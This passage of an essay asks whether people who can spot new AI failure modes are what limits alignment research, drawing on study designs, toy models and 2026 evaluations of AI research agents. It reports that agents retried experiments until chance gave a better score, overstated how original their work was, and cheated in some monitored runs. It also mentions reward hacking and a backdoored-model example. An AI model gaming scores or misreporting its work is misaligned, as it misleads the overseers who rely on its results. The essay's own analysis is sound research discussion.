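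The three strengths of the claim predict different results:

- **Weak claim:** people who tried first do better than people who only heard the explanations, at least when a taught failure mode turns up in a new setting.
- **Moderate claim:** people who mention the most flaws before anyone asks go on to do the most original research, whether they had the skill at the start or got it from the lessons. Checking this would mean following the participants for several years.
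- **Strong claim:** people who missed the flaws at the start gain little from having them explained. They do no better than the third group on the untaught half, struggle even with taught failure modes in new settings, and almost never do original research later.

About 100 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 80 percent power. In other words, if the lessons really moved the average participant ahead of about 66 percent of the third group, the study would have a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The calculation uses the standard formula for comparing two averages at the 5 percent level:

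n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² ≈ 98

An effect of 0.4 lies between the averages of 0.30 and 0.50 that Alfieri and colleagues found for assisted and guided discovery. The effect on untaught failure modes is probably smaller, and detecting an effect of 0.2 would take almost 400 people per group.

If the lessons clearly helped people who had missed the flaws at the start, that would be strong evidence against the half of the strong claim about absorbing. If they didn't help, the result would be harder to interpret. With 100 people per group, an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true effect of nearly 0.3 in either direction. The lessons might also have been too short or badly taught. A defender of the strong claim and a critic who blames the teaching would both have predicted this failure, so the researchers would need to try several teachers and a longer course before concluding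 much.

The average might also rise while everyone remained well short of what original research requires. The experimenters could check for this by giving the same plans to a few dozen working alignment researchers and counting how many people in each group reached the working researchers' level.

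## Whether the ability to find problems is what limits alignment research

Even if a test showed that very few people can find new failure modes unprompted, and that original alignment research depends on those people, a shortage of them might not be what limits the research. A bottleneck is the input whose increase would most raise output. Few people can tune a concert piano, but a city that trained more tuners would not get more concerts unless pianists had been waiting for a tuner.

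A shortage of people who can find failure modes limits alignment research only if other researchers could make use of more failure modes than they already know about. If so, the field could recruit more such people or, if the skill can be taught, train them.

### A toy case

All the numbers in this example are invented. A field has 1,000 researchers, and 1 percent of them find new failure modes unaided, at a rate of one each per year. Another 200 understand the known failure modes well enough to develop fixes. The field's output is the number of failure modes that it both finds and fixes in a year. It could try to raise this in three ways:

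- **Recruitment:** double the field with newcomers who are as able as the present researchers.
- **Teaching:** train people until 3 percent of researchers find new failure modes unaided.
- **Sharing:** spread what the ten finders know until 600 researchers, not 200, can develop fixes.

| Change | Found per year | Fixed per year, at 5 person-years per fix | Fixed per year, at 40 person-years per fix |
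|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Recruitment | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Teaching | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Sharing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a fix takes 5 person-years, the field already fixes every problem it finds, so finding problems is the bottleneck and teaching helps most. If a fix takes 40 person-years, the 200 researchers can complete only five a year. Tripling the number of finders only lengthens the list of unsolved problems, while better sharing doubles output, the same gain as hiring another thousand people.

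The strong claim, that people who had to be told can't truly absorb what the finders know, rules out teaching and sharing. Some sharing might still work, since a programmer can run a test that someone else designed without absorbing the reasons for it. Recruitment could also work, because a larger field contains more people who never needed telling. The moderate claim, that the field needs finders, rules out none of the three because it leaves open whether finders have to be born with the ability.

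Alignment research has many known problems that nobody has fixed. Hubinger added five difficulties to Yudkowsky's list off the top of his head, and the off-switch puzzle was years old when Thornley won a prize for partial progress on it. This suggests that solving problems is slow and that a shortage of people who can find them is not what limits the field.

Yudkowsky can fairly reply that fixing a problem involves finding more of them. Somebody had to notice how each of the newcomer's fixes for the household robot would fail. If most of the 40 person-years go into fixes that someone good at finding problems would have rejected in an afternoon, having more such people would speed up the fixing too. But then the scarce skill is judging whether a proposed solution works, and people may be able to learn that even if they would never have thought of the problem themselves.

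### Proven geniuses and later payment

If teaching can't produce people who can find problems, funders have to look for people who already can. In point 40 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that funders can't pay $5 million apiece to proven geniuses from other fields and expect great alignment work. Those fields quickly show which results are good, and he thinks the geniuses may do worse without that feedback. They also chose a field where their talent would be easy to see, which may not have been the field that most needed it. And they probably lack what he calls the "mysterious gears" simply because hardly anyone has them.

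The last reason applies to everybody, so it doesn't show that geniuses are a worse choice than other recruits. Suppose 5 percent of geniuses can find problems, compared with 1 percent of ordinary researchers. A hundred geniuses would then cost $500 million and include five people with the ability, or $100 million for each. That might be worth paying if such people matter as much as Yudkowsky thinks. His more serious objection is that neither the geniuses nor the funders can tell good alignment work from bad, so nobody would know which five to listen to.

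He has somewhat more hope, though "not significant hope", for dividing the funding between two kinds of funder. One would credibly promise to pay large sums for good work once it had been produced. Others would advance money to people who might produce it, much as investors back a new company. The funder who pays at the end wouldn't have to predict who has the ability.

That funder would still have to recognize good work, and *AGI Ruin* says the field can't. Paying afterwards works for results anyone can check, such as Snyder's proof that two requirements for a shutdown rule conflict. It works much less well for a warning about how a far more capable AI would fail, because the funder might not be able to confirm it until the AI failed.

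### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more drastic proposal in their 2025 book. They want the world to stop developing AI that is smarter than people, and they suggest using the time to augment human intelligence. The smarter people might then solve alignment.

This fits the strong claim well, because it wouldn't rely on explanation to produce more people who can find problems. But it doesn't depend on that claim, since a person who thinks alignment is too hard for anyone alive today would have a reason to want smarter researchers even if teaching worked perfectly.

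The possible gains are large. Suppose that the ability to find failure modes follows a bell curve and that only the top 1 percent of researchers have enough of it. If an intervention raised everyone's intelligence by one standard deviation (15 IQ points) and this ability also rose by one standard deviation, about 9 percent would have enough. If the ability rose by only half a standard deviation, the figure would be about 3 percent, roughly what teaching achieved in the toy case.

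However, nobody knows how closely this ability is linked to intelligence, and point 40 gives a reason to doubt that the link is close. If brilliant physicists and mathematicians mostly lack the ability, then making more people as clever as they are may not produce it. Yudkowsky's own history is another reason for doubt. He was presumably about as intelligent in 1997 as in 2003, and he spent those years attached to a plan he later thought would have been disastrous.

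Embryo selection would also be slow, because the children would need about two decades to grow up, and no proven method raises the intelligence of healthy adults by anything like 15 points. A halt would have to last that long, and some of the people born this way might prefer to build powerful AI rather than make it safe. Teaching seems to require much less time and effort, so it would make sense to try several teachers and a longer course before starting a project that takes a generation.

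### Dividing the work

On the opposing view, researchers divide the work. One person finds a problem, another solves it, others test the solution or explain it to newcomers, and few people need to be good at everything. Yudkowsky rejects part of this in point 43, where he says that in worlds that survive, key people look for flaws in their own plans rather than leaving that to others.

The 13 defenses of image classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues defeated support both sides. The inventors should have tested their defenses better, as Yudkowsky would say. But outsiders found the flaws and published them, so later inventors could learn from them. This works as long as someone has a chance to break a system before anyone's safety depends on it.

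Finding problems and solving them can also help each other. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes this happening at the Alignment Research Center. The center has adopted the Matching Sampling Principle, which is roughly that researchers should be able to predict a model's average behavior from its internal structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. Researchers there drew many concrete technical problems from this principle. Progress on those problems clarified the overall aim, which led to more technical progress.

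Winer hopes that researchers will eventually use such predictions to estimate the chance that a model fails catastrophically, even if it has never failed in a test, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Hubinger's example of such a danger is an AI that behaves well until it sees two particular prime numbers, though the new method might also miss a trigger that well hidden. A mathematician could do valuable work on one of these technical problems without having thought of the danger. But somebody still had to pick the principle, so the example fits the moderate claim and the division of labor equally well.

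### Learners trained on other people's writing

AI models learn largely from text that other people wrote, so they are an unusual test of whether a learner who was told things can go on to do original work. They can in mathematics, where in 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed the results.

But these systems learned from practice and correction as well as from reading, because developers also train models on large numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check. Learners in the guided discovery experiments did well with that combination. The proofs show that a taught system can solve problems that others could not, but people had already posed those problems, so the proofs do not show that it can notice a problem nobody has posed.

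Models have done worse when they had to invent a new research method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialized chips and asked them to invent a better way of training models. Epoch judged their results against a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

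Sol reached 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups made the work look more original than it was.

Epoch also tried models that already knew the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it from memory, and Fable 5.1 tried it but gave up after several bad results. None of them matched the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 when it was given the text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. The models seem to have lacked ordinary skill at making experiments work, which people acquire through practice.

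Other results are more favorable to the models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (SOTA is "state of the art") describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Earlier models mostly adjusted settings, such as how long training ran, while Fable added new ideas to the best available solution. Each attempt is timed, so a model can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever is faster. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but concludes from two case studies that they can't yet do open-ended research.

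### Known alignment failures

The same pattern appears in alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten familiar failures. These included deception, flattery of users, and reward hacking (what the household robot does when it hides the mess). Each failure already had several public tests, so the agents could propose a method, train a small model for half an hour, see its score and try again.

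The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. Experienced safety researchers, 28 in all, had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted one. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person got one attempt and no results to learn from, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 scored methods, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The researchers take the results as evidence for a division of labor in which a person chooses or builds the tests, agents produce promising methods, and people refine them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

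When the agents improved their score on only one test, the gains didn't carry over to others. This is the same patching, done by a computer. The agents did better when they had to satisfy three to five tests with different sources and framings, much as people learned more from comparing several stories than from reading one. But somebody had to know which failures to test for and how to describe them from several angles. Somebody also had to think of the possibility that the agents would cheat, which they did in 2.4 percent of 1,601 monitored runs, for example by building training data that imitated the tests.

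Several writers divide the field along these lines. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) suggests giving AI the tasks with a score that anyone can check, so that people have more time to decide which scores matter and work out what could go wrong. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from conceptual research, which involves working out what researchers should aim for and how to measure it. He counts designing tests as conceptual work, although the same people usually design and run them today, and says the design is often the hardest part of an experiment.

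In the toy case, AI systems of this kind would mostly reduce the work needed for each fix. If a fix took 5 person-years instead of 40, the field would move from the last column of the table to the one before it, and finders would become the bottleneck. So progress in automating the rest of alignment research could make Yudkowsky's moderate claim more important than it was when he wrote the list.

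### Work without checkable answers

Whether AI can also do the finders' job is harder to say, but three tests from 2026 measure parts of it.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiments from published papers and made a second version of each with one flaw added, usually by changing about 2 percent of the text. A model saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the sounder version both times, so guessing would score 25 percent. The best models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored 78 to 79 percent. Models often chose the flawed version because it looked more detailed or more conventional. One model excused a leak of information into the experiment because the proposal disclosed it.

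An older model, Opus 4.6, chose correctly about 66 percent of the time but got both orders right in only 43 percent of pairs. When it was right in just one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92 percent of the time. It evidently had the knowledge to spot the flaw but didn't use it when the order was reversed, rather like the students who remembered the general's story but didn't think to use it. The task is also very different from unprompted generation, because it reveals that one of two nearly identical plans is worse.

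Arguments are closer to what the List of Lethalities contains. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle. The main test has models rate objections to written positions on philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI, and compares their ratings with those of human experts. Opus 5 had the best overall score, 73.6, where a perfect performer would get about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the objections, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her, and the index doesn't yet measure how well models come up with their own objections.

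Models did worst at choosing between research plans. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored AI-written proposals, and models had to pick which of two proposals the researchers preferred. Fable 5 was right on 60 percent of 92 pairs, and most models did little better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

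The human figure of 77 percent depends on both discussion and selection. Before researchers discussed their scores, they agreed only 53 percent of the time. After they talked in pairs, they agreed 68 percent of the time on judgments they felt sure of. The test also keeps only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. Some early disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which a colleague could easily correct. Others were about whether a technique would work. So experts do change their minds when a colleague tells them something, although greater agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

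Developers improve a model by rewarding correct answers, so a model learns more slowly where nobody can say which answers are correct. Users also can't tell when to trust it there. A person can usually check an AI's claim that a safety plan overlooks a particular failure, but there is nothing to check if the AI says the plan overlooks nothing, which is the answer that matters most before a company acts on the plan. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary experimental science and should be able to judge experimental alignment research too. They mostly have to judge conceptual research by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak check. He hopes that automating the experimental work will help with the conceptual work.

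AI could therefore make it easy to find possible problems while research remained limited by the number of people who can tell which are real. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models propose 1,000 new failure modes a year and 50 of them are real. If only the ten original finders can tell which, and each has time to examine 20, they will check 200 proposals and confirm about ten real failures, no more than they used to find by themselves. If another 40 researchers were taught to judge proposals at the same rate, the field could check all 1,000, even if none of the 40 had ever found a failure mode unaided.
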